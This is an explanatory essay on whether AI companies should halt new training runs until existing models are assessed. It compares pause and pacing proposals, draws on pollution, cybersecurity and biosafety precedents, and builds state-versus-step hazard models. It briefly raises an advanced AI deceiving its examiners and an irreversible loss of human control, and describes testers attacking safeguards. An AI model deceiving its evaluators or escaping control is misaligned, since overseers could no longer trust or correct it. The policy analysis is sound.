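# Whether to halt new AI training runs before assessing the safety of existing systems

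## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. Unlike software made for one job, a single general-purpose model can write code, summarise a contract and answer questions in chemistry. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic normally start work on a stronger model while people inside and outside the company are still testing the last one. Some critics want developers to stop training new models until they have found out how dangerous the existing ones are and repaired them.

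A company might have to decide whether to finish assessing the safety of one model, A, before it starts training another, B. Customers have used A for some months and the company's own engineers use it every day, but its safety assessment is unfinished. The testers have a fair idea of what A can do in areas such as biology, but not of how well its safeguards would withstand a determined hacker. The data and chips for B are ready, and training can begin on Monday. The danger from A grows with each month of use (a state hazard), while the danger from B comes with the step up in capability (a step hazard).

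### Where a developer can stop

AI development has more stages than "training" and "use", and the stages overlap. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risk with over 100 expert contributors, lists six: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, building the model into a system, deployment, and monitoring with updates.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. Over weeks or months, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but does not yet suit any particular use. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is one reason why the start of pre-training is a natural point to stop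 and consider whether to proceed.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a post-training method in which the developer gives the model tasks, often ones that require tools such as a web browser, and rewards it for succeeding. Developers usually alternate between RL and testing until they are satisfied with the results. RL does not need a new base model, so the company can use it to make A more capable while B is still only a plan.

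The company then uses the new model internally. Staff write code and run experiments with it, and may use it to help develop its successor. Outsiders learn little about this internal use. The company later releases the model to the public, usually as part of a system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. Most leading developers let customers use the model only through the company's own computers. Others publish its parameters, the numbers set during training. Anyone can copy such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it.

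A company that announces a halt could be stopping at any of these points, and what goes on regardless differs a good deal.

| What the developer stops | What it can still do |
|---|---|
| Pre-training of B | Sell A, use A internally, make A more capable through RL |
| RL on its most capable models | Sell A, pre-train B as a base model |
| Internal use of B | Train B to the end and test it in isolation |
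| Release of B | Train B, use it inside the company, start on its successor |

The stops that companies announced in 2026 covered different activities. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January, and Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also suspended the general release of new advanced models. OpenAI's September stop, which the company mentions in *People must remain in control of the future*, covered evaluation of its most capable models as well as training.

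For the choice between A and B, a halt means stopping new frontier training runs. A training run is one continuous use of computing power to create a model or make it more capable, so a halt covers both the pre-training of B and a large RL run on A. It does not take A off the market. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow, and people would go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today.

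### Assessing a model and repairing it

Safety assessment means finding out what harm a system could do, how likely that harm is, and whether its safeguards work. Remediation means reducing a hazard that already exists. Assessment alone does not make a system less dangerous, but people often confuse the two, as in "make the current models safe first."

Assessing a model like A has several parts. Testers work out who might misuse the model and how, which is called threat modelling. They measure how well it performs on dangerous tasks. They attack the safeguards, for example by rephrasing a forbidden request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. They also collect reports of what has gone wrong in ordinary use. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.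 These evaluators would examine the training process as well as the completed models, and help judge alignment, which is whether a model's behaviour accords with what people intend. If a fault in A comes from how the company trained it, and B is about to go through much the same process, B will probably have the fault too.

Remediation can change the model itself, by retraining it to refuse certain requests. It can also add a filter that blocks harmful questions and answers, or restrict who gets access, up to withdrawing the model altogether. Some of the work has little to do with the model's behaviour. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. If A is open-weight, there are fewer options, because it can't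 be withdrawn and users can strip out the safeguards more easily. Much of the remaining work is protecting whatever A might help someone attack, such as power grids or hospitals.

How long B is delayed depends on whether A's faults must only be identified or also repaired. Identifying them could just require finishing some tests, but repairing them could take much longer, and the delay has no obvious end if nobody knows how to repair a given fault. Halting first, in the full sense, means delaying B until both are done.

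Retraining A is also training, so a halt on all training would forbid much of the repair. Limiting the halt to runs that make a model more capable would solve this in principle, but the line is hard to draw. An RL run meant to teach A to refuse hackers' requests may also make it better at other things, and someone has to judge which kind of run it was.

### What the developer does on Monday

Four answers to the Monday question are in circulation.

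Under the halt-first ordering, the company does not start B until staff have assessed A and repaired what they find. In the meantime, the chips are used to test A or stand idle, and customers keep A unless the assessment turns up a reason to withdraw it. *Pause For Thought* summarises a 2023 debate in which David Manheim took a similar position. He argued that there should be no new frontier models until there is a regulator, something like the US Food and Drug Administration, to examine them. This is not an exact match, because his condition for resuming is a new institution rather than a repaired A. The better-known 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute is a weaker match, because it asked for a six-month pause rather than one that lasts until a condition is met.

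In the assess-first ordering, the assessment comes before any halt, not before B's training, so the name is slightly misleading. On Monday the company starts training B while the testers continue with A. The company has already specified a finding that would make it stop, such as that A can break into well-defended networks and its safeguards do not prevent this. A written rule of this kind is an "if-then" commitment. Developers are the main holders of this view, at least in practice. Rodriguez describes the present arrangement as letting companies race ahead and trusting them to brake if things get dangerous.

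If each run needs separate approval, the company spends Monday applying to a regulator or a licensed outside body. The application describes what B will probably be able to do and how the company will secure and monitor it. It may take the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given activity is safe enough to go ahead. B starts if the application is approved, and A's unfinished assessment matters only so far as it bears on B. OpenAI supports a looser version, in which a developer must show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Several training runs might fit between one threshold and the next.

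Under a speed limit, B starts on Monday, but the company may not go as far or as fast as it could. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) floated the literal form, a cap on how much frontier capability may grow in a year. Another form restricts the use of each model in building the next. Lotz writes that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving later ones. This delays internal use but not the training run. Amodei is the obvious proponent of this ordering, and he says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

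People who want to limit the speed of AI development without stopping it now usually call this "pacing", and they distinguish it from a "pause". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, who interprets a pause as stepping on the brakes, and pacing as not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says in Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) that progress should be slower than it could be, but that "pace" does not mean "stop". Another thezvi post, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reprints a letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked for the means of pacing without choosing a pace.

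The four orderings differ most clearly after Monday, for example if the testers are still working on A after six months and have found nothing alarming, or if they find the danger everyone feared.

| Ordering | A's assessment drags on and finds nothing | A's assessment finds a specified danger |
|---|---|---|
| Halt first | B keeps waiting | B keeps waiting while the company repairs A |
| Assess first | B's training continues | B's training stops |
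| Approve each run | B depends on its own application | The approver asks whether B would share the fault, and may refuse |
| Speed limit | B's training continues, within the limit | Nothing changes unless a separate rule provides for it |

If the testers find the danger, halt-first and assess-first have the same result, except that under assess-first B is partly trained by then. The policies differ mainly in the middle column, where nobody yet knows whether A is dangerous. Halt-first keeps B on hold during that time, while assess-first lets it go ahead.

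Actual proposals mix these four policies. Amodei's outline for a law, as Mathur describes it, would limit AI that improves itself, but it would also require companies to assess the risks before they begin training a new frontier model and let regulators block the run. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him on blocking models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", which is close to what OpenAI wants. A company could adopt any of the four as its own policy, or a government could impose it on every developer at once.

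### Why a permanent stop is a separate question

Halting new training runs until existing systems have been assessed assumes that training could later resume. Someone who thinks that people should never build more powerful AI would oppose a new run whatever testers learned about existing systems. *Pause For Thought* lists this "total stop" separately from the various pauses. The reasons it gives for the view are that one might expect an advanced AI to deceive its examiners, or to be so dangerous that even testing it could end in catastrophe. On either assumption, no assessment could clear a new run. Anyone who wants to halt first and resume later must therefore believe that an assessment can, at some point, reliably show that it is safe to proceed.

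People who oppose a permanent stop may still have to decide whether to assess existing systems before training new ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, but meanwhile it wants to keep building under its thresholds.

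Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wishes he would say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. The request is useful because the strength of these reasons depends on the kind of halt. The worry about rivals applies to any halt that some developers ignore, temporary or not, but mostly disappears if everyone joins. The appeal to benefits is much stronger against a permanent halt, which gives up whatever good B would have done, than against one that delays it. The belief that safe AI is possible hardly counts against halting first, since people who want to resume afterwards presumably share it.

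The two questions could still be hard to separate in practice. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett argued that a pause might be hard to end, citing temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests. If he is right, a government that chose to halt first might end up with a permanent stop it had not approved. After the debate, Manheim found a long delay more plausible than before, but he did not accept that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed it had become irrelevant.

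## Rules that stop the source before the clean-up, and when they work

Several fields outside AI have rules about stopping a harmful activity before dealing with the damage it has done. Environmental agencies try to shut off a polluting pipe before they dredge the river below it, and computer security teams disconnect a hacked machine before they repair it. Governments and scientists have also suspended whole lines of work for months or years to find out how dangerous they were. These rules include exceptions, which are at least as useful as the rules themselves for deciding whether to halt new AI training runs before assessing existing systems.

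### Polluted rivers

Sediment is the mud and sand at the bottom of a river, lake or harbour. Many pollutants stick to it, and from there they get into fish and the people who eat them. Engineers can clean up a site by dredging out the sediment, burying it under clean sand, or monitoring it while it recovers naturally. Any of these may be wasted effort if a factory upstream is still discharging the same chemicals. Regulators therefore practise source control, which means stopping new contamination before cleaning up what is already there.

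Stopping the source first is official policy in the United States. The first of four goals in the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Contaminated Sediment Management Strategy is to keep the volume of contaminated sediment from growing. *Principles for Managing Contaminated Sediment Risks at Hazardous Waste Sites* (Horinko, 2002) sets out eleven principles for the agency's site managers, and the first is "Control Sources Early". Under this principle, managers should look for every continuing source, from sewage works to eroding river banks, and work out which ones can be controlled. Ranking the sources by how much they add to the risk may help.

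The rule has exceptions. Horinko lets a clean-up begin before the source is fully controlled if the EPA believes it can control the source, or if the clean-up would do enough good even while the source keeps polluting. For example, heavily contaminated mud that could easily move downstream may have to be removed immediately.

More importantly for AI, the rule puts source control before the clean-up, not before the assessment. Managers identify the sources by investigating the site, so at least some assessment comes first. Sometimes the agency acts sooner. Stanislaus (2017), in *Remediating Contaminated Sediment Sites*, recommends early action in high-risk areas during the investigation. He quotes earlier EPA guidance that if the risk is obvious, it may be very important to start controlling major sources on land before anyone has studied the sediment well. Someone who wants to halt B before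 the testers finish with A could cite this passage, but would have to show that the risk from B is obvious.

Stanislaus also quotes a 1990 regulatory text in which the EPA promised a "bias for initiating response actions". That bias favours starting the clean-up early as much as stopping the source early. Horinko cites the National Research Council, which advised the government on polluted sediment and similarly warned that a "wait-and-see" approach can create risks of its own. So the EPA documents support acting early, but they don't require all new activity to stop until the investigators have finished.

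### Hacked computers

In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the US standards body NIST orders the work after a break-in as containment, eradication and recovery. Containment means preventing the incident from expanding. To eradicate the threat, the team then deletes malicious software, disables the accounts the intruder took over, and fixes the weaknesses that let the intruder in. Recovery returns the systems to normal use.

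Containment comes first because an intruder who is still inside the network can take over more machines while the team plans the repair. NIST's 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, since replaced, says containment "provides time for developing a tailored remediation strategy". It advises organisations to decide beforehand when they would shut a system down, disconnect it or disable only some of its functions. They should consider the possible damage, whether the evidence will survive, whether customers will lose a service and how long the measure will last. The guide's examples include an emergency fix to be removed after four hours and a temporary one to be removed after two weeks. A halt on AI training with an end date or a stated exit condition would partly address Barnett's worry that temporary bans become permanent.

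The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks, though, because containment deals with the machine the intruder has already reached. Disconnecting that machine is more like withdrawing A from the market than halting B. OpenAI's stop in September 2026 was partly containment, since it covered work with existing models as well as training. The closest equivalent to halting B would be to stop installing more computers with the same flaw, and that comparison holds only if B would share A's flaw.

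### Three halts that made time for an assessment

Pollution control and incident response usually begin after somebody has noticed damage. In three well-known cases, people stopped an activity mainly because they did not know how dangerous it was or whether its safeguards were good enough. Those cases are closer to the decision about whether to halt new AI training runs before assessing the safety of existing systems.

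| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function virus research | Deepwater drilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Two types of experiment, worldwide | New US government funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals | Drilling of new deepwater wells in US waters |
| What continued | Other gene-splicing work | Most work on natural strains, and research with other funding | Production from existing wells |
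| How long it lasted | July 1974 to February 1975 | October 2014 to December 2017 | May to October 2010 |
| What ended it | Agreement on containment in the laboratory | A new procedure for reviewing such projects | New safety rules |

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA. To copy it they put it into the bacterium *E. coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut. Eleven scientists led by Paul Berg feared that new combinations might spread from there. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA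 that can copy itself in bacteria. Researchers could still splice ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, but were asked to weigh their plans carefully.

Berg and colleagues admitted that they were concerned about "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since hardly any experimental data existed. They wanted the deferral to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the halt a rough timetable from the start.

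The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, it was held to review progress in the research and discuss how to deal with the potential hazards. Almost all participants agreed that each experiment needed adequate containment, both physical, such as a sealed laboratory, and biological, such as a bacterium too weak to survive outside. Most of the work could then go ahead, though the most worrying experiments remained off limits. The general deferral ended because scientists had a way to work safely, although nobody had yet measured the hazard.

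Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens an existing one. In 2011 two laboratories produced strains of bird flu that passed through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. After a series of accidents at US government laboratories in the summer of 2014, the White House stopped new funding for such work on three kinds of virus and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health, which eventually allowed ten to continue.

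The government commissioned a risk assessment from a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, and asked a federal advisory board on biosecurity for recommendations. Gryphon could compare the risks of different kinds of experiments, but it found the data on human error in laboratories too poor to predict how often an accident would infect someone. The board reported in May 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies was risky enough to need extra oversight. By then the main assessment was complete and the pause had lasted 19 months. The government took another 19 months to turn the advice into a procedure for reviewing projects, and lifted the pause on the day it adopted the procedure.

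On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and left BP's Macondo well leaking oil into the Gulf of Mexico. In late May, while the well was still leaking, the US Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on new deepwater drilling, which stopped work on 33 exploratory wells. A federal judge blocked the moratorium in June because he thought the department had not justified such a broad ban, and the department issued a revised one in July.

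The department's officials then held public hearings on drilling safety, containing blowouts and cleaning up spills. They concluded that drilling could resume under stricter rules for well design, cementing and blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that should seal a well if it goes out of control. BP had also sealed Macondo by then, so ships and crews were available for any new emergency. The department lifted the suspension on 12 October, about seven weeks early. The fullest assessment, by a presidential commission, came out only in January 2011 and traced the disaster to failings throughout the industry and its regulators. After the suspension ended, the approval of each well in effect replaced the general halt. Companies first had to show that they could contain a blowout, so the department did not issue the first new permit for a well of the suspended kind until the end of February.

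Each of these halts ended with conditions for carrying on rather than a finding that the activity was harmless, which suggests that an AI halt could end without proof that A or B is safe. But the three cases are only partial precedents for the halt-first ordering, because none of them required existing hazards to be fully repaired before the activity restarted. When gain-of-function funding resumed, laboratories still had the enhanced strains they had made before the pause. Existing oil wells kept producing throughout the moratorium. The cases are better precedents for delaying B until the testers know more, or have written better rules, than for delaying it until the company has repaired A.

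### Where stopping the source leaves the hazard in place

At the United Heckathorn site, on an inlet of San Francisco Bay, pollution was still a hazard almost half a century after its original source was gone. Several companies prepared pesticides there from 1947 until 1966, when United Heckathorn went bankrupt. Thirty years later, contractors dredged 105,000 cubic yards of sediment from one of the site's channels. Yet *Sediment Remedy Effectiveness and Recontamination* (2013), a review by ASTSWMO, an association of US state waste officials, reports that the channel still held enough DDT and dieldrin to threaten wildlife, and that the state still advised people not to eat the fish.

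Nothing new was coming from the pesticide works itself, but in low Earth orbit the hazard can grow even without a new source. In *Risks in Space from Orbiting Debris*, Liou and Johnson (2006) used a NASA computer model to project the number of objects of 10 centimetres or more over 200 years, assuming no launches after December 2004. In the model, roughly as many objects fell back to Earth as collisions created for the first fifty years. After about 2055, collisions created fragments faster than the atmosphere could remove them, and the total rose.

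The change in the number of objects, $N$, can be written in a simple form:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = L + C(N) - D(N)$$

Here $L$ is the number of objects that launches add in a year, $C(N)$ is the number of fragments from collisions, and $D(N)$ is the number of objects that fall out of orbit. Halting launches sets $L$ to zero, but the total then shrinks only if $D$ is larger than $C$. A collision takes two objects, so $C$ rises roughly with the square of $N$, while $D$ rises roughly in proportion to $N$. Above a certain density, debris can therefore keep increasing even without launches. In the model, this happened mostly at altitudes of 900 to 1,000 kilometres, where the air is so thin that debris stays in orbit for a very long time.

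Liou and Johnson concluded that only removing large objects already in orbit could prevent the debris problem. Launches still add to it, since every dead satellite is one more thing to hit. But a launch ban alone would fail, and engineers would probably need to launch spacecraft to remove the debris.

The problem takes a political form with fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Diplomats have discussed a treaty to ban producing it for weapons since the 1990s. The United States, Russia, Britain and France say they have already stopped this production, and want a treaty to cover only new material. Pakistan wants it to cover existing stocks as well. In 1995 the Canadian diplomat Gerald Shannon got countries to agree to negotiate by leaving this question open, but Pakistan has blocked the talks since 2009.

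Supporters of banning only the production of fissile material argue that this would at least stop the stocks from growing, while states might never agree to give up what they have or let inspectors count it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that the world has more than 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and a simple bomb needs a few dozen kilograms. A production ban would fall mainly on countries with small stocks, since those with the largest have already stopped producing. Pakistan objects that such a ban would make India's larger stock a permanent advantage. An AI developer behind the frontier could object to a training halt for the same reason if the leading companies could keep using the models they had already trained.

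### Five conditions for stopping first

These cases suggest five conditions under which it makes sense to stop an activity before assessing and repairing what it has already produced:

1. Continuing would add substantial harm during the assessment.
2. Continuing would undo the assessment or the repair, or make the results out of date before they are ready.
3. The people assessing and repairing existing hazards do not need the activity to continue.
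4. Stopping does not make existing hazards worse.
5. Those who stop control the source.

It can be reason enough to stop if continuing would either add harm or spoil the assessment. The other conditions concern whether stopping will work and what would be lost by it. They are matters of degree, and when one isn't met, a rule-maker can sometimes solve the problem with an exemption. A halt is hard to defend if continuing would add little harm and would not hinder the assessors.

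Whether the added harm is substantial depends partly on what is already there. Berg and colleagues did not ask anyone to defer making combinations of antibiotic resistances that already existed in nature, presumably because another copy would add little harm. Timing also matters. In the summer of 2010, the ships and equipment for a large oil spill were busy at Macondo, so a second blowout would have done more damage than usual. If nobody knows how harmful the activity is, as with recombinant DNA, people have to base the decision on a guess. For A and B, the relevant harm is the danger that training B adds during the months of work on A. Any danger from releasing B afterwards counts only if a halt on training is the best way to prevent it.

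Harbours are the clearest example of continued pollution undoing a clean-up. In Tacoma, engineers cleaned up a waterway, but stormwater from two eight-foot pipes brought in new phthalates, chemicals used to soften plastics. In Seattle, a clean cap was contaminated within a year, when workers at the next pier pulled out old timber piles soaked in creosote. A ban on new discharges would not have prevented this, because the pollution came from old material nearby, so it is risky to rely on source control alone.

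New developments can also make an assessment outdated. ASTSWMO asks whether the monitoring at a cleaned site would detect chemicals that nobody was looking for when it began, such as newer flame retardants. A hacker can move to other machines while the security team is still examining the first. Training B does not change A in this way, so a true finding about A stays true, but it could be much less useful if customers have moved to B by the time the testers publish it.

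Repairing or investigating a problem sometimes requires the activity that a halt would stop. During the drilling moratorium, the Interior Department had to exempt relief wells, because BP was drilling two of them to seal Macondo for good. US scientists tested the dangers of recombinant DNA by putting DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli*, a type of experiment that Berg and colleagues had wanted to defer. They did it in a high-security laboratory and found the result far less infectious than the virus. A permanent ban would have prevented this experiment, which gave the kind of evidence that the 1974 letter had lacked.

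Security teams face a similar choice when they could learn more by watching an intruder than by shutting the intruder out. NIST accepts that a team may redirect an attacker to an isolated system to watch them, but warns that delaying containment is dangerous because the attacker could gain further access. For AI, the choice depends on whether people can find and repair the faults in A without a newer model. If they need one, the halt might still allow a small, well-guarded training run for that purpose, much as the moratorium allowed relief wells.

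Stopping can itself do damage. NIST's 2012 guide describes malicious software that regularly checks whether it can reach another computer. If the team disconnects the infected machine, the check fails, and the software may overwrite or encrypt the whole hard drive. In 2010 some engineers objected that stopping work on a half-drilled well and re-entering it later carried its own risks. The lawyer Peter Huber complained more broadly that strict rules for new risks can keep older and worse ones in place. A halt on B might leave customers using A for longer, though it would not damage A in the way that disconnection can destroy a hard drive.

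The recombinant DNA halt met the last condition, control over the source, unusually well. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. The field was small, and its most prominent members had signed the letter. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, a September 2026 commentary, cites Asilomar as a precedent for managing new risks but adds that commercial rivals rarely hold back as scientific ones may. This seems the most serious difference between the DNA case and AI, because AI companies have far more money at stake than the biologists of 1974 did.

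Governments have had only partial control in the other cases. The gain-of-function pause covered US federal money, so laboratories abroad could continue with other funding. The Interior Department could stop drilling in US waters, but the contractor Diamond Offshore moved two rigs to Africa during the moratorium. Even a government with full legal authority may struggle to control a source spread among millions of people. In Puget Sound, the inlet beside Seattle, researchers found that residential land was the largest source of most of the toxic chemicals they studied. Horinko therefore asks site managers to work out which sources they can control before choosing a remedy. The company that owns A and B controls whether it trains B, but not whether its competitors train something equally dangerous.

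## How a gain in capability differs from an accumulated hazard

Source control makes sense for a polluted harbour because pollution adds up. Suppose a factory discharges ten kilograms of a pesticide into the water every month and the tide carries two away. After a year the mud holds 96 kilograms more. The pesticide in the mud is a stock, and the discharge and the tide are flows into and out of it. Each new kilogram harms the same fish in the same way as the last, and makes the clean-up bigger.

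AI capability mostly doesn't build up the way an accumulated hazard does, though some things in AI do. If capability did, every new model would add to the same danger, and it would be hard to justify training another before dealing with the existing ones.

### New models and old dangers

B may be dangerous in a way that A is not. Suppose A can help a hacker break into a company's network, while B can do that and also help someone make a biological virus more infectious. Testers who measured A's skill at hacking would learn nothing about B's ability to help with the virus. By contrast, someone who has studied the pesticide in the mud can predict fairly well what another year of discharge would do. B's unpredictability is a reason to fear it, but also a reason to doubt that assessing A would make B much safer.

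The company may also move its customers from system A to system B and switch A off. The remaining danger is then B's alone, not the sum of the two. It could even be lower than before if B is only slightly more capable and much better at refusing hackers. Pesticide in a harbour is different because each discharge adds to the contamination.

Finally, B may supply a defence. A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps attackers, but it also helps the software's owners fix those flaws if they use it first. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the same point about biology, where one level of technology can include both a widespread ability to engineer diseases and the means to detect them and develop vaccines. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from B depends on who has access to it and how quickly the defenders act.

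Three things in AI behave more like the pesticide: published weights (a model's parameters), stolen weights, and systems that depend on untested models.

| What builds up | What adds to it | What reduces it | Does a halt on training stop the growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Each open-weight release | Almost nothing | Only after developers run out of finished models to publish |
| Stolen weights | Each theft | Almost nothing | No, since thieves can still take A |
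| Systems that depend on untested models | Each new customer or product that relies on A | Testing and repairing A, or removing it | No, while A stays on sale |

Nobody can take back published or stolen weights, but the danger does not grow in proportion to the number of models. A tenth open-weight model that is no more capable than the other nine adds very little to what a criminal can already do, whereas one that is far more capable could matter more than the other nine combined.

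The systems that depend on A are the closest match to contaminated mud. Suppose a hospital uses A to sort referrals, forty other hospitals do the same, and A has a fault nobody has found. The later the testers find the fault, the more hospitals have to change their systems, and by then some may have dismissed the staff who used to sort referrals. Software that A wrote stays in use even if the hospital stops using A.

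In all three cases, the hazard accumulates through publication, theft or sale, rather than training. Strict source control would require the company to secure its weights and stop signing up customers for A. Halting B helps in one respect, because nobody can publish, steal or depend on a model that does not exist. This prevents a more dangerous addition to each hazard, but does not stop A from adding to them.

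### Hazards of staying and hazards of moving

Time affects the danger of a model in use differently from the danger of moving to a stronger one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state hazards from step hazards in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human abilities. A state hazard comes from being in a particular condition, and the total risk grows with the time spent in it. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step hazard comes from moving between conditions, and the total risk does not generally depend on how long the move takes. Bostrom's example was crossing a minefield, which running does not make safer. Some writers prefer "transition risk" to "step risk", a term that Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) traces to the philosopher Toby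 Ord.

A poses a state hazard because each month of use gives hackers another month to try its safeguards and A another month to do something its developers did not intend. The step to B is dangerous because nobody yet knows how B will behave, for example when it first gets access to a web browser. That danger passes, but B then poses a state hazard of its own, probably a larger one than A's. So the company has to consider A's monthly danger, the danger of the step, and B's monthly danger.

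Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the decision to one facing a patient with heart disease who needs a risky operation. The chance of dying on any one day without the operation is small, but the risk accumulates. Waiting makes sense if a more skilful surgeon may become available, but not if the operation will be just as risky next year. He credits Binder with the rule that waiting should end once safety is no longer improving, in proportional terms, faster than the background danger accumulates.

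The size of the state hazard depends on what one counts. In 2014 Bostrom thought a global catastrophe very unlikely within a decade if technology stood still, so he believed a delay of that length would do little harm. In the 2026 paper he considers only the interests of people now alive, and waiting looks much more harmful because he counts the 170,000 who die every day of disease, old age and other causes, many of whom superintelligence might have saved. Delaying B does harm if B would prevent these deaths, but A does not cause them, and assessing A would not reduce them. In the comparison of A with B below, state hazard means only the danger from the model in use.

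### A formula for both hazards

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts both hazards into one equation. The catastrophe in question is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard rate, $\lambda$, is the chance per month that it happens now, given that it has not happened already:

$$\lambda = [h(F) + k(F)\dot{F}]\,e^{-S}$$

- $F$ is the capability of the most advanced model. It runs from 0, for AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work.
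- $\dot{F}$ (also written $F'$) is the speed at which capability is rising, in units of $F$ per month. During a complete halt it is zero.
- $h(F)$ is the state hazard, the monthly danger of operating a model of capability $F$ before anyone has done safety research.
- $k(F)$ is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained. Multiplying it by the speed turns it into a monthly figure, which can be added to $h(F)$.
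- $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, and $e^{-S}$ is the fraction of the danger that remains. With no knowledge, $S$ is 0 and the fraction is 1. Adding about 0.69 to $S$ halves the danger.

Gan compares the two hazards to those of a mountain expedition, in which climbers face one danger from each day they spend high up and another from each stretch they climb. Climbers who take twice as long spend twice as many days on the mountain but still have to cross every stretch.

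The same result follows from the equation. To find the total danger $H$ of raising capability from 0 to 1 in $T$ months, add up the hazard rate over those months. With no safety knowledge,

$$H = \int_0^T [h(F) + k(F)\dot{F}]\,dt$$

In a short time $dt$, capability rises by $dF = \dot{F}\,dt$, so $dt = dF/\dot{F}$. Substituting this gives a sum over levels of capability instead of months:

$$H = \int_0^1 \frac{h(F)}{\dot{F}}\,dF + \int_0^1 k(F)\,dF$$

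The speed cancels out of the second term. If developers go half as fast, $\dot{F}$ halves at every level, so the total state hazard doubles while the total step hazard stays the same.

As an invented example, suppose the climb takes six months, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a total step hazard of 0.14. The total hazard is 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.20. If the climb takes twelve months, the total is 0.12 + 0.14 = 0.26. A total hazard $H$ corresponds to a probability of $1 - e^{-H}$, so the slower climb raises the chance of catastrophe from about 18 to 23 percent.

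Safety knowledge can reverse this, because $e^{-S}$ multiplies both terms:

$$H = \int_0^1 \left[\frac{h(F)}{\dot{F}} + k(F)\right]e^{-S}\,dF$$

The slower climb is safer if the extra months let researchers learn enough to cut the hazard by more than about 23 percent throughout it. The step hazard then falls too, but only because developers know more when they take each step. Gan proves that if safety research produces nothing, holding back capability research with a constant limit on its computing power raises the total danger.

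During a halt, the step term disappears and only $h(F)e^{-S}$ is left, but the company still has to take the step later if it intends to resume. Gan therefore values a short stop by comparing the later hazard that research during the stop removes (the share removed multiplied by the hazard still ahead) with the danger of standing still meanwhile. The stop is worthwhile if the hazard removed is larger, assuming that the company afterwards continues exactly as it would have done.

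The equation leaves out some accumulated hazards. Its state hazard depends only on the most advanced model, so A's danger drops out of the calculation when B arrives. This is reasonable if the company can switch A off, but not if A's weights are on thousands of other people's computers. Gan also covers only loss of control, so a criminal's use of an obedient model to attack a hospital does not count. The halt-first ordering depends most on the basic version's assumption that safety knowledge gained on today's model protects equally well against every stronger one. But B might misbehave in ways that A did not.

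### Risk from time and risk from progress

Gan's accounting resembles an earlier one by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who considered technology as a whole. In their simplest model, the level of technology alone determines the risk at any moment of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something equally bad and permanent. Faster progress lowers the total risk by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level, if technology eventually becomes safe. If it never does, catastrophe is certain in the long run, whatever the speed.

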